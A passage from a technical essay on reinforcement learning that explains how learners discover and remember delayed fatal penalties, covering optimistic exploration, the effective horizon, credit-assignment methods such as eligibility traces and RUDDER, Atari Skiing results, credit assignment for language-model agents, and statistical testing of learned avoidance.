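As a learner gets better at survival, it takes fatal actions less often and so moves further from these assumptions. Szepesvari pointed out that if behaviour becomes optimal, the share of bad actions falls to zero and his theorem no longer applies as stated, although he expected the same rates to hold. For death the effect is mostly harmless, as it was in the corridor. It is dangerous when the learner has rarely tried a fatal action and still rates it too highly, perhaps because it has survived it so far.

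### The combination lock

All of these estimates assume that the learner reaches the relevant states, which can take a long time. For example, a combination lock might require 20 correct binary choices in a row. Each correct choice moves the learner one position along, a wrong one ends the episode, and only the last correct choice gives a reward.

A learner that presses at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. Epsilon-greedy choice doesn't help at the beginning, because every reward so far has been 0, so every estimate is 0 and no action looks better than another. A better learning rate doesn't help either, because the estimates stay at 0 until the learner receives a nonzero reward.

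Some locks are this hard for every learner. If a learner can't tell whether a choice was right until it has made all 20, it has to search through the combinations, and even if it never repeats one, it needs about half a million tries for an even chance of opening the lock. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that no algorithm can avoid this worst case in deterministic tasks. But in the lock above, a wrong choice ends the episode immediately, so a learner that uses this information can open the lock in at most 21 episodes.

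### Optimism about untried actions

The learner can do this by assuming that every untried choice is highly rewarding. At the first position, it picks one of two untried choices. If the episode ends, it learns that the choice is worth nothing and picks the other one next time. It then reaches the second position, where both choices are again untried, and repeats the process. The learner therefore fails at most one episode per position.

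Three well-known algorithms turn this into a guarantee that the cost is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon:

- E3, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 1998, keeps a model of the states it has visited often enough to trust. It either follows a good plan within that known region or plans a route out of it.
- R-max simplifies this by pretending that every insufficiently tried action leads to the maximum reward forever, and then planning as if that were true. The plan leads either to real reward or to something new.
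- The Q-learning variant of Chi Jin and colleagues, from 2018, needs no model. It starts with high estimates and adds a bonus to each target, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tries.

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the number of steps R-max needs in a deterministic task is at most the number of states times the number of actions times the episode length. For the lock, that is 20 × 2 × 20, or 800 steps, compared with about two million for random play.

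An optimistic learner seeks out untried actions, including fatal ones, because it assumes they all lead to high reward. If each wrong choice in the lock kills the learner, it dies up to 20 times. In a noisy world, one death is weak evidence about an action, so an R-max learner that requires 100 tries before it trusts its record may die 2,000 times. Without a reset, the learner dies the first time it meets a fatal action that it hasn't tried.

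These are still far fewer deaths than random play would cause. Where resets are easy, optimism is probably the best way to find out which actions kill. But an optimistic learner can't avoid an unfamiliar danger unless someone tells it which untried actions to be pessimistic about.

Whether a purist may use optimism depends on how the algorithm applies it. R-max starts with an optimistic estimate and corrects it using later rewards. The bonus in Jin and colleagues' method looks more like an inner reward, and a strict reading of the no-inner-reward rule would exclude it. But the bonus fades with experience, and the learner ends up with the best policy for the environment's own reward, so the purist would seem to gain little by excluding it.

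### Deaths that only skilled play reaches

Most practical learners explore by making random moves, without optimism, so how soon they discover a danger depends on where it is. A beginner falls into a pit next to the starting square within the first few seconds and keeps falling in until it learns to avoid it. It can die in the last room only after it has become good enough at the game to get there.

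Suppose the walk along the cliff edge is 400 steps long instead of 100. With an exploration rate of 0.1, a learner that knows the way gets across about once in 25,000 attempts and falls in the rest. If the corridor's choice between "take" and "leave" is on the far side, and the learner needs more than a hundred deaths in the corridor to learn the right choice, it needs more than 2.5 million attempts at the cliff edge.

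Lowering the exploration rate to 0.01 raises the chance of getting across to about 37%, and a hundred deaths in the corridor then take fewer than 300 attempts. But the learner also tries each action it doesn't currently favour only a tenth as often, so if it wrongly believes that a safe alternative on the far side is bad, it will take longer to find out.

Atari games show the same tension. According to Carmack's *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, a learner that picks its best-rated action 90% of the time scores much worse than one that does so 99% of the time. In *Qbert*, the player spends about half the game at the edge of the board, where a random move in the wrong direction loses a life. A learner gets plenty of data about falling off the board, but much less about whatever kills good players later in the game.

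This matters for claims about whether a learner has learned to avoid death. Deaths fall steeply early in training because the learner is eliminating the common causes. The rarer causes come up only after that, when the death curve may already look flat.

### Why practice often beats the worst case

The worst-case figures greatly overestimate the experience needed for many tasks, including the corridor. With gamma at 0.99 and 100 cells, the formula for Q-learning gives about 80 billion samples just to learn that "take" is worse than "leave". The Q-learner from the worked example, with alpha at 0.5, learns this in fewer than 20,000 steps. The corridor has no noise, but the formula has to allow for a lot of it.

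Laidlaw and colleagues looked for what makes real benchmarks easy. They collected 155 deterministic tasks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated video games) and 33 small grid worlds. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. For each task they listed every state and transition, sometimes tens of millions of states, so that they could calculate the exact Q-values of a player that always moves at random.

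In 104 of the 155 tasks, a learner can behave optimally by always picking the action that would earn the most reward on average if every later action were random. PPO, a popular deep learning method, solved 80 of these 104 tasks within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51.

They built a simple algorithm on this observation, called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step of the episode, it works as follows:

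1. It tries every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, it plays randomly to the end of the episode, and it does this m times.
3. It averages the total rewards, keeps the first action of the best sequence, and moves on to the next step.

If random play's values are already good enough, k can be 1. Otherwise the algorithm has to look further ahead before it lets random play take over. The **effective horizon** combines both costs in one number:

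H = k + log_A(m)

GORP needs a total of T² × A^H steps, where T is the episode length and A is the number of actions. H depends on a depth k and on m, the number of random continuations GORP needs for an even chance of finding the best policy, with k chosen to make H as small as possible. In the worst case, the exponent is T, so the task is tractable if H is much smaller than T.

In the first 50 steps of *Freeway*, an Atari game about crossing a road, H is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps for that task, but PPO and a deep Q-network each solved it in fewer than 1.5 million steps.

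Across the tasks that each method solved, the number of steps predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed and 0.74 with the number the deep Q-network needed. The two methods' step counts correlated with each other about as strongly, at 0.77. For the worst-case formula, the correlations were 0.24 for PPO and 0.15 for the deep Q-network. The predictions from H were still typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for the deep Q-network, so they are better for ranking tasks than for planning a training budget.

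Random play helps with delay in a way that supports the purist. If every right move earns a point, but the learner receives all the points at the end of the episode, the effective horizon stays as short as if each point had arrived at once. The corridor is also as easy as possible by this measure. The learner has no choices left after "take", so random play has exactly the correct value there, and GORP needs a single death to discover it. (GORP adds up whole episodes. An ordinary Q-learner doesn't, so it can be slow even when the effective horizon is short.)

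The method fails for deaths that only a skilled player reaches. Suppose a learner can sell its parachute for +1 at the start of the combination lock. Opening the lock leads to a jump, which gives a reward of 100 with a parachute and kills the learner, for a reward of 0, without one. Ignoring discounting, keeping the parachute is worth 100 to an expert but only 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, to a random player, who almost never reaches the jump. A learner using the random player's values should therefore sell. To find that keeping the parachute is better, it must look 15 choices ahead, which means evaluating more than 30,000 sequences, each with many random continuations.

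The effective horizon gives designers a practical test for a delayed penalty. A designer can check whether a player acting at random suffers the penalty more often after the bad choice than after the good one. If so, a learner with simple exploration has a fair chance of discovering it. If the penalty falls only on those who play well for a long time, the worst-case figures become relevant again.

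The evidence is also limited in ways that matter for death. At 15 decisions a second, 200 steps are about 13 seconds of play, so the tasks contain no penalties that arrive minutes later. Laidlaw and colleagues' proven bound for calculating H assumes that no reward is negative, which excludes the corridor's reward of −100. For full-length games, they could only compare scores. GORP beat both deep learning methods in two of seven Atari games and at least one of them in three more.

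In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the same 155 tasks random by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action repeats. In more than half of them, choosing the action with the highest value under random play still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. They replaced GORP with SQIRL, which uses a neural network to estimate those values from random play. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and the deep Q-network solved, and none of those where both failed.

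In this version, the required data grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best action and the next best, as measured by random play (with a few steps of lookahead if needed). If random play reaches a danger a tenth as often, the gap is about a tenth as wide, and detecting the danger takes about a hundred times as much data.

### Frames and hours on Atari

Learners that do better than the worst case still need far more experience than people by most measures. The standard budget in Atari research is 200 million frames, which is 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. *UpperBound 25 talk notes* compares this with the roughly one hour a graduate student needs to reach a similar level. Specialised learners needed billions of frames for some games, and one billion frames is more than six months of play.

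If a life lasts half a minute, 200 million frames contain about 110,000 deaths, while the student dies about 120 times in the hour.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the student has spent twenty years learning that objects persist and that falling is bad. Carmack suggests that a newborn baby who mastered a video game within a month of opening its eyes would impress everybody. This is a fair point about learning ability, but it is awkward for the purist, because it implies that the student's advantage comes largely from what they knew before the game gave them any reward.

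Learners now need much less experience. A newer benchmark, Atari 100k, allows only 100,000 decisions, or just under two hours of play. Carmack credits two learners, BBF and EfficientZero, with dramatic improvements in data efficiency. He cautions that the results are noisy, that the benchmark uses deterministic games, and that some of the data-efficient systems run far too slowly to play in real time. In 2025 he still saw a gap of orders of magnitude between learners and people on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, the games with the rarest rewards.

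Atari 100k's budget of just under two hours also limits how often a learner can experience deaths that come late in a game. A full game of *Pitfall!* lasts 20 minutes, so the budget allows only five full games, and the learner could encounter a penalty in the last minute at most five times.

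## Carrying a late penalty back to the choice that caused it

A learner that encounters a late penalty only five times has to learn a lot each time. One-step Q-learning, the method from the worked example, learns very little, because each death moves the penalty back only one step. Tracing a reward or penalty to the earlier choice that caused it is called **credit assignment**, and some learners do it far faster than others with the same reward.

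### Counting the deaths in the corridor

The original corridor has 100 cells, a penalty of 100 and a gamma of 0.99. Here the learning rate alpha is 0.1, and all estimates start at 0. Each trip updates 101 entries in the table, one for "take" and one for each cell.

It helps to track what share of the penalty each entry has absorbed. A share of 1 means that the entry includes the penalty at its full, correctly discounted value. Each death moves the last cell's share a tenth of the way to 1. Every other entry moves a tenth of the way to the share that the next cell had before this trip, because the learner updates an entry before it updates the one after it:

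new share = 0.9 × old share + 0.1 × next cell's old share

Tossing a biased coin gives the same numbers. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.1, and somebody tosses it once per death. What is the chance of at least j heads so far? If the latest toss is tails, the earlier tosses must already have included j heads. If it is heads, they need to have included only j − 1. The chance of at least j heads is therefore 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the old chance of at least j − 1, which is the rule above. The last cell's share is the chance of at least one head, the share of the cell before it is the chance of at least two, and "take" is 101 entries from the end. For a corridor of n cells:

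share that has reached "take" after k deaths = chance of at least n + 1 successes in k trials, each with probability alpha

The bait needs no such journey, because the learner receives it on the same step as the choice:

estimate for "take" = (1 − 0.9ᵏ) − 36.6 × share

| Deaths | Share of the penalty at "take" | Estimate for "take" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | practically 0 | +1.00 |
| 800 | 0.9% | +0.65 |
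| 835 | 2.7% | just below 0 |
| 900 | 12% | −3.5 |
| 1,007 | 50% | −17.4 |
| 1,200 | 97% | −34.6 |

The learner prefers the bait until its 835th death, when the estimate falls from +0.03 to below 0. Those 835 deaths take about 84,000 steps, or an hour and a half of play at 15 decisions a second. It takes 1,007 deaths for half the penalty to reach the estimate. After the 835th, the learner dies only when it explores, so with an exploration rate of 0.1, the last 172 deaths take about 3,400 episodes.

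*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of one-step updates needed can grow exponentially with the delay. In the corridor, the growth depends on the learning rate. With a constant rate, the number of deaths before the learner stops preferring the bait grows roughly in proportion to the delay, and it takes 101 deaths when the rate is 1. With rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the penalty has to pass through 101 averages in a row, and the learner keeps preferring the bait for more than 10³⁵ deaths.

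### Learning from the whole episode

In **Monte Carlo** learning, the learner instead waits until the episode ends and uses the return it actually received as the target for every choice along the way. In the corridor, the return from "take" is −35.6, so with alpha at 0.1 the estimate moves from 0 to about −3.6 after one death. From the second episode on, the learner leaves.

The drawback is that returns are noisy. Suppose that each step through the corridor, except the fatal one, also gives a reward of +10 or −10, decided by a fair coin toss. These rewards don't depend on the choice at the start, and they average out to zero, but every return includes them. A single return from "take" now has a mean of −35.6 and a standard deviation of about 65. It is positive about 29% of the time, and if that happens on the first attempt, the learner gets no sign that "take" was a bad choice.

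Noise can also produce false alarms. If the corridor is harmless and has the same random payments, "take" is worth +1, but the first return is negative almost half the time. The same rule that lets the learner avoid a real danger after one experience then makes it avoid a good choice until exploration leads it to try "take" again.

This affects one-step learning less, because every reward passes through many partial averages on its way back. If the learner kept taking forever with alpha at 0.1, its whole-episode estimate would fluctuate around the correct value with a typical error of about 15, and its one-step estimate with a typical error of about 5.5. In Arjona-Medina and colleagues' terms, delay causes bias in one-step learning (the estimate stays near its wrong starting value) and variance in whole-episode learning.

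### Between one step and the whole episode

An obvious compromise is to add up the actual rewards for a fixed number of steps, say m, and use the current estimate for everything after that:

target = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γᵐ⁻¹ rₘ₋₁ + γᵐ × best estimate m steps later

This is usually called an n-step return, but I use m because n is already the length of the corridor. When m is 10, the penalty can move back ten cells with each death. "Take" then needs 11 successes in the coin model instead of 101, and the learner stops preferring the bait after 58 deaths.

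**Eligibility traces** remove the need to choose a single m. Each table entry has a trace, which the learner sets to 1 when it uses the entry and then multiplies by γλ at every later step, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. When a reward differs from what the learner predicted, it corrects every entry in proportion to its trace, so entries for recent choices change most and those for distant ones change a little. With λ = 0 this is one-step learning, and with λ = 1 it amounts to using the whole return.

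On the first death, the trace of "take" is (γλ)¹⁰⁰. With λ at 0.95, "take" receives only 0.6% of the penalty it would receive from the whole return, which is too little to outweigh the bait. The corrections to the cells in between add to the effect of later deaths, and the learner stops choosing "take" after ten deaths. If λ is above about 0.965, one death is enough.

| Method, with alpha at 0.1 | Deaths before the learner prefers to leave |
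|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | 835 |
| Ten-step returns | 58 |
| Traces with λ at 0.95 | 10 |
| Whole-episode return | 1 |

The corridor makes longer returns look better than they would in most tasks, because the learner has nothing left to decide after "take". Usually the learner makes more choices, some of them at random, and an actual return includes the results of those random moves. A good choice followed by an exploratory step off a cliff looks like a bad choice. Watkins's version of traces avoids this by cutting them whenever the learner takes an action that it doesn't rate best. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and many available actions, fewer than one trace in 10,000 then survives 100 steps.

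*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in Agent57, whose rule for cutting traces, Retrace, cut them too aggressively when the learner explored. Never cutting them helped in many games with frequent rewards, but did worse when the stored experience came from behaviour unlike the learner's current behaviour. The paper's chosen version keeps the trace as long as the chosen action is rated almost as good as the best one. In tests on eight games, this version helped most where rewards were rare and the delay was long.

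Kapturowski and colleagues also removed a bottleneck that the table learner doesn't have. A deep Q-network usually computes its targets from an older copy of itself, which keeps training stable but delays new information until the next copy. If the network copies itself every 8,000 steps and treats each cell separately, a penalty that moves one cell per copy needs 800,000 steps to reach "take", or about 15 hours of play. They computed the targets from the current network instead, and ignored updates that would push an estimate too far from the old copy's. Removing this change hurt performance more than removing any other.

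### Replaying a death backwards

A Q-learner can also store an episode and update its steps from last to first, as the model-based learner did in the worked example. One pass was enough in that example because alpha was 1.

The benefit of updating backwards nearly disappears when alpha is small. With alpha at 0.1, a backward pass gives the last cell a tenth of the penalty, the cell before it a hundredth, and "take" 1 part in 10¹⁰¹. In the coin model, updating backwards equals exactly 100 extra tosses, so the learner needs 735 deaths instead of 835.

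But the learner doesn't need new deaths for this. It can make 735 backward passes over its memory of the first death, which takes about 74,000 updates and a fraction of a second of computing. Replay therefore uses more computation to avoid further deaths, which is well worth doing if each death destroys a robot. It is less worthwhile in a noisy world, where a single remembered episode may be unrepresentative.

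### RUDDER: paying for the change in the forecast

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, moves the penalty itself to an earlier step. It works as follows:

1. The learner plays complete episodes and records the total reward of each.
2. It trains a neural network with a memory (an LSTM) to predict that total from the sequence of states and actions, and to give its current prediction at every step.
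3. It replaces the reward at each step with the change in the prediction, counting from 0 at the start.
4. It trains an ordinary learner, such as Q-learning, on these new rewards.

The method assumes no discounting, so the total reward for a trip through the corridor is 1 − 100, or −99. Once the network has learned that "take" leads to −99 and "leave" to 0, its prediction drops to −99 as soon as the learner chooses "take". That choice now has an immediate reward of −99. The walk and the fatal step each have a reward of 0, because the prediction stays at −99 throughout. With alpha at 0.1, a single update puts the estimate for "take" at −9.9.

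The prediction task is easier than Q-learning because the network is trained directly on the final result of each finished episode, which doesn't have to be passed back through a chain of estimates. It also helps with noise. In the corridor with random payments, each +10 or −10 changes the prediction on the step where it occurs, so it is no longer attributed to "take". Arjona-Medina and colleagues compare this to a watch repairer deciding whether one brand is worth repairing. If the repairer knows from past deliveries how much bad weather adds to delivery costs, they can separate that amount from the costs specific to the brand.

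A predictor can be accurate and still credit the wrong step. If the network had to predict only at the end, it could predict correctly from the learner's position in cell 100, without using the choice that led there. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. Requiring a prediction at every step makes the first choice useful, because the network has nothing else to predict from yet.

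On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than Monte Carlo learning and exponentially faster than eligibility traces. Adding it to PPO improved Atari scores, most of all in games with delayed rewards. RUDDER's network can predict a penalty only after training on examples of it, so the method can prevent deaths only after the first few have occurred.

Later methods simplify the redistribution. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several, including one that fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the episode's total, and one that divides the total equally among all the steps. Equal division is crude but works surprisingly well in the corridor, where each of the 101 steps gets −0.98, so "take" looks bad after one death. In a task with more choices, harmless choices would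 look as bad as the one that caused the penalty until the learner had averaged over many episodes.

### Whether RUDDER still uses the environment's own reward

RUDDER derives all its rewards from the environment's own reward, though it seems to break the rule against inner rewards because it gives the learner rewards on steps where the environment didn't give them. No designer specifies which actions are dangerous, and the total reward for each episode stays the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing rewards this way leaves the best policies unchanged, even when the redistribution is poor. A poor redistribution slows learning, but it can't make the fatal choice optimal the way the survival bonus did. A purist can therefore reasonably accept RUDDER as a better way to learn from the same reward.

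The discount factor complicates this, because the proof compares undiscounted totals. With a gamma of 0.99, a learner in a corridor of 1,000 cells should take the bait, since the penalty comes well after the break-even delay. RUDDER moves the penalty to the first step, where it isn't discounted, and the learner no longer takes the bait. The designer probably wanted that, but RUDDER has changed which behavior is optimal as well as how credit is assigned.

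*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) moves further away from using only the environment's reward. Its learner stores every state so far in the episode and trains a network to predict each new reward as a sum of contributions from earlier states. The learner then gets a state's learned contribution as an extra reward as soon as it reaches that state, so credit doesn't have to pass back through all the steps in between.

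The test used a task with three rooms. The first contains a key, the second contains apples worth 1 point each, and the third contains a door that gives 5 points if the learner has the key. The apple room lasts 60 steps, and its points don't depend on the key. A standard learner collected the apples but didn't consistently pick up the key. With the extra reward, it learned to do both, and that reward spiked when it picked up the key.

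This method has no guarantee like RUDDER's. Raposo and colleagues say they can't promise optimal credit assignment, and that when several states predict the same reward, nothing determines which of them gets the credit. In one of their experiments, the learner maximised only its own synthetic version of the environment's reward. On a strict reading this is an inner reward, although all the information still came from the environment.

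### Skiing as a natural experiment

That experiment used *Skiing*, an Atari game that tests credit assignment unusually well, though nobody designed it for that purpose. The player skis downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible. According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021), the game penalizes the player for time as it passes, but adds five seconds for each missed gate only at the finish. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole reward as arriving at the end. In both accounts, the learner receives the penalty for missing a gate at the top of the slope only when it reaches the bottom.

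The scores are negative and seem to count hundredths of a second, since a near-optimal run takes about 500 decisions, or 33 seconds, and the best possible score is −3,272. On that scale, the five-second penalty for missing a gate lowers the score by 500 points.

| Player | Score | Training frames | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | −3,272 | – | – |
| Average human | −4,337 | – | – |
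| Random play | −17,098 | none | – |
| DQN | −29,751 | 200 million | about 0.9998 |
| Rainbow, an improved DQN | −12,958 | 200 million | – |
| MuZero | −29,968 | 20 billion | – |
| R2D2, fixed discount | −4,596 | – | 0.9999 |
| R2D2, choosing its discount | −3,851 | – | 0.99 to 0.9999 |
| Agent57 | −4,203 | 78 billion to pass the human | 0.99 to 0.9999 |
| C-DQN | −3,697 | 200 million | about 0.9998 |

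In the Atari game Skiing, MuZero and DQN (the deep Q-network) both score much worse than random play, although MuZero, a planning program from DeepMind, far exceeds human scores in most Atari games. Their scores are close to −30,000, which is the penalty for spending 300 seconds on the slope without missing a gate. According to a 2021 paper, a run in which the player slows down significantly lasts 4,500 decisions, which is also 300 seconds. These learners seem to have learned to delay finishing.

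Discounting can make delaying the finish the right decision. Waiting for one more decision loses about 6.7 points for time, but it also delays the penalty at the finish, shrinking it by a fraction 1 − γ. At a γ of 0.99, waiting is worthwhile if the penalty is above 667 points, so a skier who has missed two gates should delay finishing for as long as the game allows. At 0.9998, waiting would be worthwhile only after 67 missed gates, and judging by its score, random play misses only about 17. The DQN in the table used the same settings as C-DQN, apart from the quantity it minimised in training, so discounting probably doesn't explain why DQN failed.

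A low gamma also makes the learner give little weight to the gates. At a gamma of 0.99, a 500-point penalty that arrives 500 decisions later is discounted to 3.3 points, which is less than the learner loses by finishing one decision later. At 0.9999, the same penalty is discounted only to 476 points.

Agent57 handles this by learning 32 policies at once, with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999 and different amounts of curiosity. Before each episode, a separate selection rule picks one of them, based on the undiscounted scores that each has recently achieved. On *Skiing* it soon settled on a high discount factor. Even so, this was the last of the 57 games in which Agent57 passed the human score, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute the delay to the high variance that comes with a high gamma. Fixing gamma at 0.9999 for every game made R2D2, the program on which Agent57 builds,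 very unstable. (Their text says that this version beats the human score on *Skiing*, but their table puts it slightly below.)

The most relevant result here is from the version of R2D2 that chooses its own discount factor, because it has no curiosity bonus and so learns from the environment's reward alone. Its average score was better than Agent57's. For both programs, the margin over the human score is smaller than the spread between training runs, so "about human level" is a fair description.

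Later learners needed far less experience:

- The learner of Raposo and colleagues reached human level in under 1.5 billion steps, against 43.5 billion for Agent57's best run. They report large differences between runs, and their learning curves show only the four best.
- C-DQN, a version of the deep Q-network designed to converge, used less than 0.1% of Agent57's computation. Its designers tuned the settings so that gamma would suit this game, and they say that the comparison with Agent57 is therefore not fair.
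- The program of Kapturowski and colleagues passed the human score in all 57 games within 390 million frames. Its largest improvement was on *Skiing*, where it needed 721 times fewer frames than Agent57. That works out at about 110 million, or three weeks of continuous play.

*Skiing* is easier in one respect than many tasks with delayed penalties. The number of missed gates appears at the top of the screen, so the learner can see that it has done something wrong long before it receives the penalty.

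### Language-model agents with one reward at the end

Much of the newest work on credit assignment concerns language models that act over many turns, for example by searching the web or shopping online. Developers often train them on a single reward at the end, based on whether the task succeeded. A run may contain dozens of turns, each with hundreds of words.

GRPO, a common method, runs the same task several times, compares each run's final reward with the group's average, and gives every action in a run the same credit or blame. This is whole-episode learning with a baseline, and it has the same weakness of not separating useful actions from harmful ones. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) shows a failed run in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, in which every action received −2.50, including the useful ones.

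Finer comparisons can make things worse. GiGPO, another method in the same example, compares actions that different runs took from the same state. It gave −4.00, the heaviest blame in the run, to a step that correctly completed part of the task, because the runs used for comparison later succeeded. The paper's own method, BEACON, gives credit for reaching such milestones. The examples were chosen to illustrate the paper's case, so they don't establish how often these errors occur.

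*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the two kinds of comparison separately for each decision. It estimates how critical a decision was from how improbable the response was under the model's own probabilities. On ALFWorld and the shopping benchmark WebShop, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it had the highest average success rates of the methods compared and needed almost no extra computation.

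Recent work has also returned to RUDDER's idea. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains a predictor of whether the task will succeed, and uses changes in that probability to credit the actions that preceded them. If a search raises the predicted chance of success from 30% to 50%, the search gets credit immediately. The method relies less on the predictor when it is unreliable, and it improved results on five benchmarks with three underlying models. *TRACE* (2026), which assigns rewards to individual turns, also describes its method as related to RUDDER.

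*From Outcomes to Steps* adds the predictor because of a weakness in the usual alternative to GRPO, a critic, which is a network that estimates future reward much as Q-values do. A critic can predict returns well on average and still become worse at ranking actions, especially those far from the final reward, so checking only its average accuracy would miss the problem. Similarly, in the corridor after 800 deaths, the estimates for most cells are close to correct, but the one for "take" still has the wrong sign.

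Two other methods ask the language model itself where the credit belongs:

- *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) works backwards from the outcome. As *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes it, the model reviews a finished run and uses what it now knows to revise the estimated value of each step.
- *Self-Credit* (2026) uses the summaries that a model writes when its record of a long task needs shortening. The model cites the turns it considers critical, and the method compares the cited actions across successful and failed runs before giving them extra weight. It beat the strongest competing methods on search and research tasks.

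These two methods are harder to classify than RUDDER because the final reward still determines whether a run was good, but the model judges which turns mattered using what it learned from human text before this training began. In the corridor, a similar learner would identify "take" as the likely cause after the first death because it had already been trained on text about traps.

Failed runs are easy to generate in all of these tasks, but even a large number may not be enough when penalties are rare. If a bad choice leads to disaster in one run out of a hundred, and the training compares eight runs at a time, about 92% of the groups contain no disaster, and so no penalty that any method of credit assignment could trace back to the choice.

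## Testing whether the avoidance lasts

A disaster that happens in one run in a hundred is hard both to learn from and to test for. A learner may survive a week of trials because it has learned to avoid the danger, because it was lucky, or because each trial ended before the danger arrived. Even a learner that has learned to avoid the danger can forget how if its training continues.

### Freezing the learner before counting deaths

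Exploration causes some deaths during training, even for a learner with perfect Q-values. These deaths count as harm done during training, but only deaths with exploration switched off show what the learner has learned.

To count those, a tester saves a copy of the learner, called a snapshot, and lets it play with exploration and learning switched off. If learning stays on, the learner changes during the test, and results from the first thousand episodes may not describe the learner that plays the last thousand.

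Test episodes also need to last long enough for the delayed penalty to occur. In a corridor of 100 cells, a learner that always takes the bait will record no deaths if the tester cuts off every episode after 50 steps.

### How many clean episodes are enough

If a snapshot dies in a fraction p of its episodes, the chance that it gets through N episodes without dying is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on the death rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

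(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 episodes without a death, the bound is about one death in a thousand episodes, so the test can't show that the learner is any safer than that. A learner that dies on average once in 1,000 episodes has a 5% chance of passing, and one that dies once in 2,000 has a 22% chance.

If a life lasts half a minute, 3,000 lives take 25 hours to play. Showing that the death rate is below one in a million takes 3 million lives, or nearly three years of play, although a fast simulator can shorten that. A single death during a test of N lives raises the upper bound on the death rate to about 4.7/N, so the tester would then need about 4,700 lives, instead of 3,000, to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

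The formula treats episodes as independent chances to die, which they may not be. If neither the game nor the snapshot has any randomness, 3,000 episodes from the same start will be identical. And if the dangerous choice comes up in only one episode out of 50, 3,000 episodes test it about 60 times, so the upper bound on the chance of choosing wrongly is 5%. Starting some test episodes just before the choice gives more information for the same playing time.

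Testing many snapshots and keeping one that passes can also mislead testers. If 20 snapshots each die once in a thousand episodes on average, there is a 64% chance that at least one survives 3,000 episodes. The chosen snapshot therefore needs a fresh test.

### How a network forgets what killed it

A learner that stores its estimates in a table keeps avoiding the penalty because the entry for "take" doesn't change until the learner takes again. In a neural network, the estimates share weights, so updating other estimates can change the one for "take" even if the learner hasn't taken again.

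Many deep learners reduce this problem with a **replay memory**, a store of past steps that they train on repeatedly. According to *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026), nearly all of them still follow the original deep Q-network, which keeps the last million steps, samples them at random and discards the oldest first. At 15 decisions a second, a million steps cover about 18.5 hours of play, so a learner that stops dying has no deaths left in its memory a day later. It then trains only on safe steps, which don't correct its estimates for dangerous states if those estimates drift upwards. Eventually the learner may die again, which puts new deaths into its memory and teaches it to avoid dying for about another day.

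Exploration can prevent this where a single random move leads to death. In the corridor, an exploration rate of 0.1 keeps about 8,000 deaths in a memory of a million steps. But if dying takes a long run of bad moves, random exploration rarely produces a death, so a skilled learner has almost no new deaths to learn from.

### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

The best-known demonstration is in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2016). In its task *Adventure Seeker*, a player stands on a hill that rises from a height of 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. Each step moves the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and gives a reward equal to the player's height. The episode ends if the player falls off either edge.

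Falling carries no penalty, but the player stops receiving reward after it falls. With a gamma of 0.99, for example, staying near a height of 0.9 gives a discounted return of about 90, so the best policy is to stay on the hill. To do this, the player only has to move right when it is below a certain height and left when it is above it.

A deep Q-network quickly learned to do this and stopped falling. As training continued, it began moving right from every position and walked off the hill again. Lipton and colleagues attribute the direction to the reward, which increases with height on every safe step. Once the falls have left the training data, the data contain no evidence that the hill ends.

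They found a similar problem in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Each step gives a reward of 1 until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. A perfect policy never fails, but the deep Q-network settled into a constant rate of failure.

As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues tried replaying catastrophic states more often, but this did no better than the ordinary deep Q-network. They suspect that the learner also needs a notion of a danger zone around the catastrophe. Panahi and colleagues offer a related explanation. They show that training on isolated steps gives bad targets, because the target for each step depends on the estimate for the next state, which may never be updated itself. Replaying a stored death can keep the estimate for the fatal step low, but if the steps leading up to it are no longer stored, the penalty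 can't affect the estimate for the earlier choice.

### The intrinsic-fear penalty

Lipton and colleagues' own remedy is a second neural network, the fear model F, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the **fear radius**. It works as follows:

1. After each catastrophe, the states within the fear radius before it go into a danger memory, and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe memory.
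2. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from both. It never discards a danger state, which is practical because catastrophes become rare.
3. The Q-learning target includes a penalty for entering a state that the fear model considers dangerous:

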